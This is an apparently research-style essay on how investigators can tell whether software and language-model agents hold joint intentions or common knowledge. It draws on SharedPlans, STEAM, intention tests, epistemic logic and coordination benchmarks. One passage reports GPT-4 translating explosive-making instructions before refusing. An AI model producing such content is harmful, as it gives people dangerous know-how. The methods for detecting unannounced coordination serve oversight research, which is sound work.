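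Most such plans are partial. The group may not have settled the recipe, Kate may know that she is making mushroom puffs but not yet how, and some jobs may be unassigned. For an unassigned job, Grosz and Kraus require the members to believe that someone in the group or an outside contractor could do it, and to consider committing themselves to seeing that it gets done. This should lead someone to volunteer or ask another member. Suppose nobody has told A or B to check that the old backups still open. If their SharedPlan includes this check, one of them should raise it, whereas two agents that are each working only on their own task may both leave it undone.

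The two theories give different reasons for the duty to inform. Tambe points out that in SharedPlans, an agent reports a finished step because it intends that the group do the next step, which the group can't do until it knows the previous one is finished. The agent must therefore reason about how the steps depend on each other, whereas the joint persistent goal requires the report directly. If A finishes the last step and nothing depends on it, the joint persistent goal still predicts a message, but the SharedPlans argument from the next step no longer applies.

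### Changing the plan together

Agents who share a partial plan can fill it in differently as the work proceeds. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, describe two people who both intend that they make dinner tonight. One then settles on Martha's house and the other on Larry's. To prevent this, Grosz and Hunsberger add a rule that participants may update their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with the group's decisions. In a longer draft, they separate this rule from the requirement that all the participants' intentions about the activity have the same content. Two agents' plans may match at first by luck, but the rule explains why they still match after several changes.

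The rule leaves room for private choices. Once the group has assigned the copying to A, A can choose a copying tool alone, but it may not change the old database's closing date alone, because that date belongs to the joint plan. The group can also delegate such decisions to one member. For software, Grosz and Hunsberger require a stated procedure that specifies what each agent can put forward and when, which combinations of replies count as a decision, and how every member learns the result. An investigator can look for such a procedure in the records and check whether changes to shared dates and formats came before or after a decision.

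Grosz and Hunsberger apply their model to Searle's business-school graduates and conclude that only those with a pact have an intention about what the group is to do. This seems right, but a graduate without a pact could privately hope, and even plan, for the whole class to help humanity. The rule about updating separates the two classes more clearly, because only a member of the class with the pact needs a group decision before changing what the class is to do. Unlike Gilbert, Grosz and Hunsberger do not allow a shared intention that no participant personally intends to act on, so they side with Bratman about insincere agreements.

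### STEAM and the helicopters

Tambe built these ideas into a working system called STEAM after problems with simulated helicopter pilots. The pilots were software agents that flew attack missions in a military training simulator, in companies of up to eight. Programmers first gave them coordination rules for particular situations. For instance, a scout had a rule to tell the waiting helicopters when it had finished scouting. These rules worked with two or three pilots and few enemy vehicles, but larger and more complex missions in 1995 and 1996 produced unforeseen failures.

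| What went wrong | What STEAM does |
|---|---|
| The commander ended the engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position | An agent must establish mutual belief that a team activity is over before ending it |
| One pilot finished processing its orders early and left the others at the base | Members commit to the mission together before anyone starts |
| The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest waited indefinitely for its report | The others infer that the scouting has failed, and return home if nobody can replace the scout |
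| The orders assigned nobody to scout, and the company waited indefinitely | Another part of the company takes over the scouting |
| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who planned a needless detour | The pilot reports that the detour is no longer needed |

The first and last failures are breaches of the duty to inform. The programmers had already tried fixing failures by adding a rule for each one, but new failures kept appearing. STEAM instead gives every agent a general model of teamwork, made up of 283 rules that don't mention helicopters. Each agent keeps a private record of what it believes and a separate record of what it takes the team to believe. When its private record contains a reason to end a team activity and the team record does not, the agent has a goal to tell the team. Tambe reused all 283 rules for transport helicopters and 110 of them for simulated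 soccer.

Pilots that announced everything would swamp the radio channels, so STEAM weighs the cost of a message against the cost of confusion. An agent sends a message if

τ × *C*ₘ > *C*,

where τ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, *C*ₘ is the cost of the resulting confusion and *C* is the cost of the message. If A puts the chance that B has missed the copying failure at 0.1, and a wasted day for B costs 50 times as much as a message, then the expected loss from silence is 5 and A should write. If B is certain to have seen the failure, τ is 0 and A can stay silent.

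In Tambe's tests, a team that used this calculation completed the attack mission under six different sets of conditions. A cautious team that always communicated also succeeded, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer run in real time. A reckless team that sent messages only when confusion would be very harmful got stuck before reaching the battle position, even under normal conditions. The theory requires a commitment to reach mutual belief, and sending a message is only one way to reach it. An investigator who finds that A never reported a failure should therefore check whether A had reason to think B had seen it.

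### Whether a trained model intends anything

STEAM's agents have intentions in the functional sense because programmers gave them a place to store goals, along with rules for keeping those goals. Nobody writes goals into a trained neural network this way, so we first have to ask whether it intends anything at all. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition based on why an agent chose its action. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

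In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If leaving it alone also brought the payout, it would be worth 10, which is at least 6, so Bob intends the payout. If leaving it alone also destroyed Alice's car, it would still be worth 0, so the car was a side effect. In general, the condition is

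expected value of the actual choice ≤ expected value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed.

Some choices are explained only by several reasons together, so the definition also allows sets of outcomes. Guaranteeing both the payout and the destroyed car would also satisfy the inequality, so Ward and colleagues require the smallest set that satisfies it, which excludes the car.

Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome that it wants only as a means to something else. In the case of private adaptation, A keeps the old database open only so that crashes of B's service don't fill A's error log. If B's service were guaranteed to run anyway, A would have no further reason to keep the database open. A therefore intends that B's service run, although it has no joint intention with B. A second intervention, silencing the error log, tests whether the log is A's only reason. If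 A then closes the database on B, the log was the only reason. If A still keeps the database open, it has some other reason to protect B's work, though this could be an instruction or general caution.

### From behaviour to intention

Investigators usually can't see what a trained model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that uses only behaviour. The investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions provably agree if the agent makes the best choice under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so.

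Ward and colleagues apply this version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In earlier experiments, one agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

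Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Instructed to make the user say "banana", the model steered the conversation towards the fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but kept trying when the user mentioned an apple. The test worked less well in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest that the model may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that naming it changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harm. The added sentence was supposed to hold one outcome fixed, but it also gave the model new information and perhaps a different goal, which is a problem for any test that intervenes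 by editing a prompt.

The definition also covers less than the word "intention" usually does. It concerns the reason for a choice, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future. An agent could have a reason for each step and still have no settled plan that carries over from one step to the next.

### What a definition for groups would need

Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, and leave models with several decisions to future work. A version for groups would need at least one decision for each agent and would have to treat shared success differently. Suppose A and B agree that both will back up the same table, and each is certain that the other will do it. A then believes the table will have a backup whatever A does, and so does B about its own action. Under the definition, an agent doesn't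 intentionally cause an outcome it believes it can't affect, so neither intends the backup they agreed on. If each thinks the other might fail, it can count as intending the backup only for the cases in which its own copy makes the difference.

A group version of the test would need a second kind of intervention, which changes what B intends while leaving the result within reach, because agents can each intend the joint result without acting together. Each of Searle's graduates without a pact, for example, intends that humanity benefit, and might stop working if this were guaranteed. If B drops the move and another program can do B's part equally well, an agent that was acting *with* B should at least find out what happened and reconsider the plan, whereas an agent that only wanted the move done can carry on with the replacement. B's other behaviour would have to stay the same during the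 test, because otherwise A may just be reacting to a change in B's work.

### Why language-model agents are harder to check

In the older programs, one could look up an agent's intentions. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) represents each intention as an action paired with a time, stored in a database next to the agent's beliefs. The database is coherent only if the agent believes it can carry out all its intended actions together. A household robot that can afford either food or cleaning equipment, but not both, can't coherently have entries for buying both unless it believes it can get more money in between. One can find out what this robot intends by reading its entries, and whether a STEAM agent has dropped a team goal by checking whether the team activity is still running.

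An agent built on a language model usually has no such register. It has a network's weights, a prompt and a growing record of text. A's task file may give the move as its goal, but this shows only what someone asked A to do. A may write a plan that mentions B and then take steps that don't depend on the plan. One way to check is to remove or change the plan and see whether A's later choices change. But if this also removes information that A needs, the result will be as ambiguous as the one about explosives.

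This affects the duty to inform most, because that duty depends on what an agent privately believes. A STEAM agent believes that the goal is impossible if its private record lists it as impossible. A language-model agent, A, may have received the error message from the failed copy without working out that the whole move is now impossible. If A says nothing to B, it may have no commitment to B, or it may have failed to draw the conclusion. Asking A directly can prompt it to work out the answer on the spot. A better method is to rerun A several times from the moment before its silence and ask the question in only some of the runs. If A mostly recognizes in those runs that the move is impossible, it probably had the information it needed, but this doesn't show that it had already reached the conclusion when it stayed silent.

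## Finding out what the agents know about each other

If A doesn't tell B that a copy failed, A may just think B has already seen the error message. To interpret silence like this, the investigator has to establish what each agent knew and what each knew about the other's knowledge.

### Levels of knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define the levels for a group of computers that exchange messages. For any fact *f* and a group consisting of A and B:

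- E(*f*), "everyone knows *f*", means that A knows *f* and B knows *f*.
- E²(*f*) means that everyone knows that E(*f*) holds, so A knows that B knows *f*, and B knows that A does.
- E³(*f*) puts another "everyone knows that" in front, and so on for every higher number.
- C(*f*), common knowledge, means that all of these hold, without end.

Mutual knowledge of *f* is just E(*f*). Halpern and Moses also require that agents know only true things, and that an agent's knowledge depend only on what it started with and what it has observed since.

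They illustrate the gap between the first two levels with an old puzzle about children who have been playing in the mud. Suppose Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see every forehead except their own. Let *m* be the fact that at least one child is muddy. Alice sees Bob's mud and Bob sees Alice's, so both know *m*. But Alice doesn't know that she is muddy. For all she knows, Bob sees only clean foreheads, so she doesn't know that Bob knows *m*. Likewise, Bob doesn't know that Alice knows *m*. So E(*m*) holds, but E²(*m*) does not.

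The missing level affects what the children can work out. Their father announces to the whole group that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that they are muddy themselves. The first time, Alice and Bob both answer "no", because each sees mud on the other. Alice can now reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, known that he was the muddy one, and answered "yes". He answered "no", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer "yes" the second time. Without the announcement, Bob would have answered "no" whether or not Alice was muddy, so she could not have learned anything from his answer.

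The father's announcement therefore helped the children even though they already knew what he told them. With *k* muddy children, they need the *k*th level of knowledge but start with only level *k* − 1. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would have been "no help at all". The effect of a message can thus depend on whether the listeners know who else heard it, and an investigator can test for that difference.

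### Messages that may get lost

It is harder to make a fact public by sending messages than by speaking to a group. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on hills above an enemy-held valley. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

The first general sends a proposal to attack at dawn, and it arrives. The first general doesn't know it arrived and won't attack without an acknowledgement. The second general sends one, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, which would take another message. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the generals always lack the next level.

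Halpern and Moses turn this into a proof for any two agents whose messages may get lost. It relies on two properties of knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge, each agent knows that it is. And if an agent can't distinguish two possible courses of events, it knows the same things in both.

1. Suppose *f* is common knowledge after *n* messages have arrived, and the last one went to B.
2. A then knows that *f* is common knowledge.
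3. A can't tell whether the last message arrived, since only a further message could have shown this. For all A knows, it got lost.
4. Whatever A knows is true in every course of events that A can't rule out. So *f* would also be common knowledge if the last message had got lost and only *n* − 1 had arrived.
5. The same argument removes the next message, and the next, until none is left. (When the last message went to A, the agents swap roles.)

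So *f* can be common knowledge after any number of messages only if it would have been common knowledge without them. Suppose the generals have a plan that guarantees they attack together or not at all. A general who attacks then knows that the other is attacking, knows that the other knows this, and so on, so the attack is common knowledge. But the generals don't attack if no message arrives, so in that case the attack isn't common knowledge. By the proof, it never becomes common knowledge, so the plan never leads to an attack. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalized the problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

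The theorem leaves some ways to get common knowledge. If all the agents can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Agents can also start out with common knowledge, as licensed drivers do about the meaning of a red light. If a developer gives every agent in a system the same instruction, and each agent knows that all the others have it, the instruction could work the same way.

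Many tasks also don't need the guarantee the generals wanted. A can keep the old database open until B reports that it has switched. If B's report gets lost, A keeps the database open longer than necessary, which uses some extra storage but breaks nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out cooperation between A and B over an unreliable channel.

### Why many confirmations can still fail

Even after a long exchange of confirmations, the levels still missing from common knowledge can matter a great deal, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In this game, two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The situation is either favourable or unfavourable, and the risky action pays off only if the situation is favourable and both players take it. The first player learns which situation they are in. If it is favourable, the first player's computer automatically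 sends a message to the second player's, which automatically confirms it. The computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message gets lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

Suppose that taking the risky action together in the favourable situation pays each player 1, taking it alone costs 4, and the safe action never costs anything. The situation is favourable with probability 0.4, and each message gets lost with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the first player plays safe when the situation is unfavourable. The rest follows one message at a time:

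1. A second player who has received nothing can explain this in two ways. Either the situation is unfavourable (probability 0.6), or it is favourable and the first message got lost (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02). The former is 30 times as likely, so the second player plays safe.
2. A first player who has sent a message and received no confirmation also has two explanations. Either the message got lost (0.05), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). The chance that it arrived is therefore only about 0.49. If it didn't arrive, the second player plays safe, so the risky action is worth at most 0.49 − 0.51 × 4, or about −1.6. The first player plays safe.
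3. The same comparison applies at every later stage. The earlier of the two possible losses is always slightly more likely, and in that case the other player plays safe.

Both players therefore play safe even after a thousand messages, although both know the situation is favourable. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) confirms that this is the only equilibrium in which the first player plays safe in the unfavourable situation. If it were common knowledge that the situation is favourable, both players taking the risky action would also be an equilibrium. But *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that this is not an equilibrium at any finite level of knowledge.

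This result depends on the exchange of confirmations having no agreed end. Suppose the exchange always stops after one message and one confirmation, and the first player takes the risky action only if the confirmation arrives. The second player doesn't expect a reply, so not getting one doesn't suggest that the confirmation was lost. The confirmation arrived with probability 0.95, so the risky action has an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 for the second player. The players still lack common knowledge, but both have good reason to act. An investigator should check whether the agents expected another reply before treating an unanswered last message as a failure to agree.

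### How confident the agents need to be

The same payoffs give a general threshold. If *q* is the probability that B will act, A's expected payoff from acting is

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 4 = 5*q* − 4.

This is above zero only if *q* exceeds 0.8. In general, if acting together gains *g* and acting alone loses *c*, A should act only if *q* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*).

But B faces the same choice, so A's estimate of *q* depends on how confident B is about A. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) deals with this by replacing knowledge with belief of at least some probability *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if all the agents believe it with probability at least *p*, all believe with probability at least *p* that they all do, and so on.

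To establish this, it is enough to find an event such that, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened and also believes the fact in question with probability at least *p*. One doesn't have to check infinitely many levels.

Suppose a supervisor sends A and B separate copies of a notice that the new database is ready. Each copy has an independent 0.05 probability of getting lost, and both agents know this procedure. When both copies arrive, A assigns probability 0.95 to B having one too, and B does the same for A. It is then common 0.95-belief that the database is ready. If each agent acts whenever it gets the notice, each can be confident enough that the other will act, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.8. If a quarter of the copies got lost, the probability would be 0.75 and the agents should not act.

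*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar result by adding a mediator to Rubinstein's game. When the mediator informs both players in the same way, they can coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough, given the payoffs, even though it is at most mutual knowledge which game they are playing. So how agents get their information can matter more than how many levels of knowledge they have.

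However, agents can be highly confident and still not act. If A and B each expect the other to stay put whatever the notice says, both can reasonably stay put. So they may have understood a public notice even if they don't act on it.

### Public facts that are not common knowledge

Common knowledge can fail even when no messages are lost. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argued in 2018 that people can lack it even about something in plain view. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) quotes his case. Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners, are on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast isn't taller than 100 cm, pays $100. It seems obvious that the mast's height is public enough for them to press.

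But nobody judges height exactly. Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman and, for all he knows, only 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did look 290 cm tall to her, then for all she would know, it looks only 280 cm tall to him. After 20 such steps, the chain reaches a case in which the mast looks only 100 cm tall and may be no taller than that, so Roman and Columba lack common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm. Lederman argues that for practical purposes common knowledge doesn't exist, because inexact knowledge is so widespread.

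Bozdag and Roy accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge in this sense. They reply that "public" means something else, which David Lewis had already described. On this account, a fact is public if some shared situation, such as the boat standing in full view, meets four conditions:

- It gives everyone reason to believe that it obtains.
- It gives everyone reason to believe that the others have this reason too.
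- It gives everyone reason to believe the fact.
- Everyone draws conclusions by the same standards.

From these conditions, Lewis derived an endless series of reasons to believe, reasons to believe that others have such reasons, and so on. Roman has a reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall. He can't rule out 290 cm, but that possibility doesn't give him a reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall. So he never gets a reason to take the next step down the chain, even though he can't rule that step out.

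The reply explains how something can be public without being common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy don't dispute Lederman's argument about the sailboat, take no position on his more general claim, and leave cases like the coordinated attack to later work. Roman and Columba's stakes also suggest that they don't need certainty. They stand to gain $1,000 and lose $100, so each should press if the chance of success is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

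The sailboat argument seems weaker for agents that read text. Two agents that receive the same sentence receive exactly the same characters, so a notice that says "Friday" doesn't look slightly different to each of them. The problem can return when the notice is vague. If it says the old database will close "soon", A may take this to mean two days and B a week, and each may be unsure how the other understood it.

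### Agreeing without announcing a choice

Agents sometimes settle on something that none of them has announced. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) proves under what conditions the result is common knowledge. In one example, two agents have to agree on a number. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they tell each other these values over a reliable channel. The first agent then picks the smaller value without announcing it. It could equally have picked the larger one, and the second agent can't observe which it picked.

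It is common knowledge that the first agent chose 0 if and only if it is common knowledge that its strategy is to take the smaller value. If the second agent doesn't know the strategy, it can't tell which value the first agent chose. If the second agent knows the strategy but the first doesn't know this, then the first doesn't know that the second has worked out the choice. A gap at any higher level also prevents the choice from being common knowledge.

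A and B might have to choose between two closing dates that they have discussed in the channel. If it is common knowledge that A always takes the earlier date, they don't need another message. If B only suspects that A does this, the investigator shouldn't infer common knowledge from their discussion of the dates.

Knowledge short of common knowledge can also be useful, as Sierra Miranda and Studer show with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose the second player holds a 1 and the third holds a 2, which can be played only after the 1. The first player can give the third player a hint about the 2 and rely on the second player to infer that she must hold the 1. She can infer this only if she knows that the first player would have told her if she had no 1. The hint is therefore safe to give only if the first player knows that she knows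 this strategy.

Sierra Miranda and Studer define agreeing on a value as having common knowledge of it. This is weaker than a pact, because the second agent may have deduced what the first would do, without either accepting a commitment.

### How well language models track what others know

An agent may have all the information it needs about its partner and still fail to work out what the partner knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 models with a game in which two players must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word fits the first profession, one fits the second, one fits both more loosely, and one is a common word unrelated to either. For a surgeon and a cook, the list could be *scalpel*, *recipe*, *knife* and *house*.

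Rocca and colleagues varied which players knew their partner's profession, and always told both players who knew what. If a surgeon and a cook know each other's professions, both should choose *knife*. If only the surgeon knows the partner's profession, both should choose *recipe*. If neither knows, *house* is the only choice that doesn't rely on private information.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected almost every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew, most models succeeded in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games, mainly because the player who knew failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither knew, most models did no better even with a prompt telling them to think about the other's knowledge, and they nearly always failed with other prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that instruction. Its lead may partly reflect its own word associations, since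 it generated the scenarios. But its difficulty in the last condition suggests that even a strong model can treat its private knowledge as if its partner shared it.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines longer chains, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. The paper points out that such a question can be easy. If all four saw the cake being moved for the last time, and all know that the others saw it, the answer is where the cake is now. The paper counts a question as fully fourth-order only if each of its four layers depends on a different event. Only 2.5 per cent of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier test, met this standard.

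They then wrote 1,000 questions that do meet the standard at their respective levels, and gave them to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The average scores fell sharply with the number of layers:

| Layers of belief | Average accuracy when answering directly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 44.6% |
| 3 | 43.6% |
| 4 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% |

Extended thinking raised the average on four-layer questions to 60.5 per cent for the narrative versions of the stories. In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories scored about 9 per cent on questions with four or five layers. You et al. examined two smaller models more closely and found that many of their wrong answers would have been correct for a question with fewer layers.

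People coordinate well in daily life despite scores like these, probably because a public event makes such chains unnecessary, as in the easy version of the cake question. An investigator should therefore be warier of explaining an agent's behaviour by a long chain of private inferences than by a notice everyone saw.

Models may also have memorized well-known puzzles. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) avoids this by altering the muddy-children puzzle. In one version with ten children, the muddy ones say in the first round that they know they are muddy. The model, as one of the children, sees one muddy child and has to say whether it is muddy itself. It must be clean, because a muddy child could know in the first round only by seeing no other muddy children.

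These tests concern what each model works out. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a whole group can approximate common knowledge. Several agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and have to unlock a door at the same moment. They write all their messages in one transcript that everyone can see. The group would count as having approximate common knowledge if three things happen within a short period: the agents' beliefs about the key and about each other's beliefs agree, the agents acknowledge this to each other (for instance by writing "I know that you know"), and none of them revises these beliefs for at least three turns.

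The design compares three prompts. One lets the agents talk freely, another asks them to state their own belief, and the third also asks them to state what the others believe and acknowledge what the others know. Song and colleagues predict agreement of at least 0.9 with the third prompt, but they report no results from running the experiment.

The design also has two weaknesses as a test of common knowledge. Under the third prompt, agents are told to use the phrases that count as acknowledgement, so they could meet that criterion just by following instructions. And since every message is visible to everyone under all three prompts, the comparison can't show whether making messages public matters. Song and colleagues plan to study partial and unreliable communication later.

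### What to record and what to vary

For agents A and B, the investigator can start with a record of who received what and what each was told about the others.

| What the record shows | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The notice was in A's input and in B's | Both could know the fact |
| A's input also showed that B had received the notice, and B's showed that A had | Each could know that the other knows |
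| Both received it in one channel and had been told that the other reads it | Both had reason to treat the fact as public |
| The notice was no longer in A's context when A acted | A may have lost the information |

The first row requires evidence that the text reached the agent. Halpern and Moses note that if processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, all the levels of knowledge coincide, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. A shared folder usually doesn't give language-model agents common knowledge, because they may have opened different files at different times. Agents may also not know that a store is shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the experimenters presented the shared memory to each agent as private.

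An agent's current context also matters. Halpern and Moses distinguish knowledge based on an agent's complete history from knowledge based on its current state, in which it may have forgotten things. The full log corresponds to the complete history and can include text that the agent no longer has. Suppose software replaces older messages in A's context with a summary. The summary might keep the closing date but omit the list of agents that received it. A would then still know the date but would no longer know that B knows it.

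The investigator should also look for signs that B took in the notice. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how people establish shared information in two steps. One person presents it and the other accepts it, perhaps only by continuing the conversation in a way that shows understanding. Silence is ambiguous, and in the paper's simulations of people, shared understanding collapsed when senders took silence for acceptance and there were many alternatives to choose from. So if B plans its switch around Friday, that is better evidence that it knows the date than if it simply doesn't object.

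With more than two agents, the record has to cover each channel separately. According to *Faulty Communication*, the e-mail game's result also holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. If A and B share one channel and B and C share another, posting a notice in both channels doesn't by itself make it public among all three.

*Comparing public and private notices.* An experiment can show whether the agents used what the record shows they could have known. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to switch to the new database at noon, with the same payoffs as before: 1 for switching together, −4 for switching alone and 0 for not switching. In some runs, a supervisor posts "The new database is ready" in a channel that both know they both read. In the other runs, each agent gets the same sentence in a private message. The agents learn the same fact about the database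 either way, so if they switch more often after the public notice, each may be taking account of what the other knows.

The agents may also just treat a channel post as more official than a private message. To check this, the investigator can add runs in which the private message truthfully says that the other agent has received the same message, including this statement. Other runs can replace that statement with an irrelevant one of the same length. If agents respond to what the other knows, only the statement about the other agent should make them switch more often.

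Reducing the penalty for switching alone provides a further check. If the penalty is only 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. An agent that thinks the other has an even chance of switching should then switch even after a private notice, so the difference between responses to public and private notices should shrink or disappear. If the difference is as large as before, the agents are probably responding to the form of the notice.

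Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. The agents might not be tracking each other's knowledge, or each might have guessed that the other received the same private message. The investigator can ask them about this in separate runs, so the question doesn't influence their choices in the main experiment. Each condition also needs many runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

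### Common knowledge without a joint intention

Suppose A and B pass this test by switching together after a public notice but not after private ones. This is good evidence that each takes account of what the other knows. But an agent that cares only about its own payoff would do the same, because the public notice makes the other more likely to switch. Searle's example of the graduates without a pact shows that making such agents' goals common knowledge as well would not give them a joint intention.

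The muddy children coordinate precisely without acting together. After their father's announcement, all the muddy children answer "yes" in the same round, each by reasoning about what the others know. But each child is only trying to find out whether their own forehead is muddy, and in the original story each wants to stay clean and would love to see the others get dirty. Even if all of this were common knowledge among them, they would still have no joint intention.

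## Ruling out coordination without a joint intention

The muddy children act in step by working out what the others know, but software agents can do so for simpler reasons. These include common training, private adaptation, obedience, using what another agent left behind, and treating one's own choice as a sign of what a copy will choose. An investigator can test each explanation with a control, a second version of the situation that lacks the feature the explanation depends on.

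### Similar training

Suppose B writes its billing code for the layout that A is about to give the new database, though B has never opened A's file. Before looking for a hidden channel, the investigator should find out how often B would choose that layout without information from A.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured a baseline of this kind in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, which called for answers such as a city, a colour or a positive number. In the picking arm of the experiment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination arm, subjects earned a reward only if their answer matched that of another subject of the same kind, and in the divergence arm only if the two answers differed. Subjects could not communicate with each other, and the models answered each question in a fresh session with no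 memory of earlier ones.

The outcome measure was the agreement rate, the chance that two independent answers match. If a model names Paris 70 per cent of the time and Tokyo 30 per cent, two copies of it agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

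An agreement rate of 72 per cent overstates the copies' ability to find a partner, because they already agreed 58 per cent of the time with nothing to gain from it. The incentive probably contributed more than the 14-point difference, since the coordination and divergence prompts told the models to think thoroughly and the picking prompt did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement fell from 57 to 45 per cent among the 14 models still available. Even so, well over half of the matching needed no attempt to match.

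The models did adapt to the task. Asked for a positive number, they chose 1 in only 5.8 per cent of cases when picking freely, but in 78.8 per cent when rewarded for matching. The number 1 is a focal point, an option that stands out enough for agents to converge on it without communicating. Choosing it requires only a guess about what others will find obvious. Some models departed from the average pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when rewarded for matching (79 per cent) than when picking freely (89 per cent), and Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself about 92 per cent of the time in all three arms, even when rewarded for differing.

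Common training makes it harder for agents to differ when they need to. An agent that chooses a letter at random will differ from its partner 25 times out of 26, whatever the partner does. Across all the questions, copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for people. Agreement between copies fell to 12 per cent when Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, so the copies didn't lack alternatives.

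The original prompt described the partner as another language model, and two variations described it as an identical copy or as another person. The variations changed the models' reasoning traces, the text they write for themselves before answering. When the partner was described as a copy, the models wrote more about uniquely obvious answers if they had to match, and more about choosing at random if they had to differ. But this description raised agreement by only 1.7 points in the first case and lowered it by only 2 points in the second.

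The likely reason is that the models could do little with the information. For an agent that wants to match its partner, the most obvious answer is a good choice whether the partner is a copy, another model or a person. An agent that wants to differ from its copy learns that they will probably think alike, but the copy learns this too and may reach the same "unusual" answer. Only real randomness or a difference in their inputs would lead them to different answers, and an agent doesn't produce real randomness by writing about it.

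The investigator can also replace one of the copies with a different model. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can pay 5 to show Bob the animal, or send a free signal with a light. The pair earns 10 if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Since the players have never agreed on what the light means, the sensible choice is to pay.

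Gemini 3 Pro instead used the light, consistently turning it on for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. In one failed game, Gemini and GPT-5.2 read the light in opposite ways, and each described its own reading as the natural one. Gemini's success with its copy therefore came from a shared habit. Other models had no such habit but behaved as if they did. GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal in about 75 per cent of cases, but in only about 5 per cent once Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the light.

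Pairing different models is becoming a weaker control. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) revisits this result with newer frontier models and finds that their programs do work together across model families, even in newly designed kitchens for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Different models also agreed more often than people did in Ballestero and colleagues' work. Two models from different companies may therefore behave similarly enough to coordinate without any contact.

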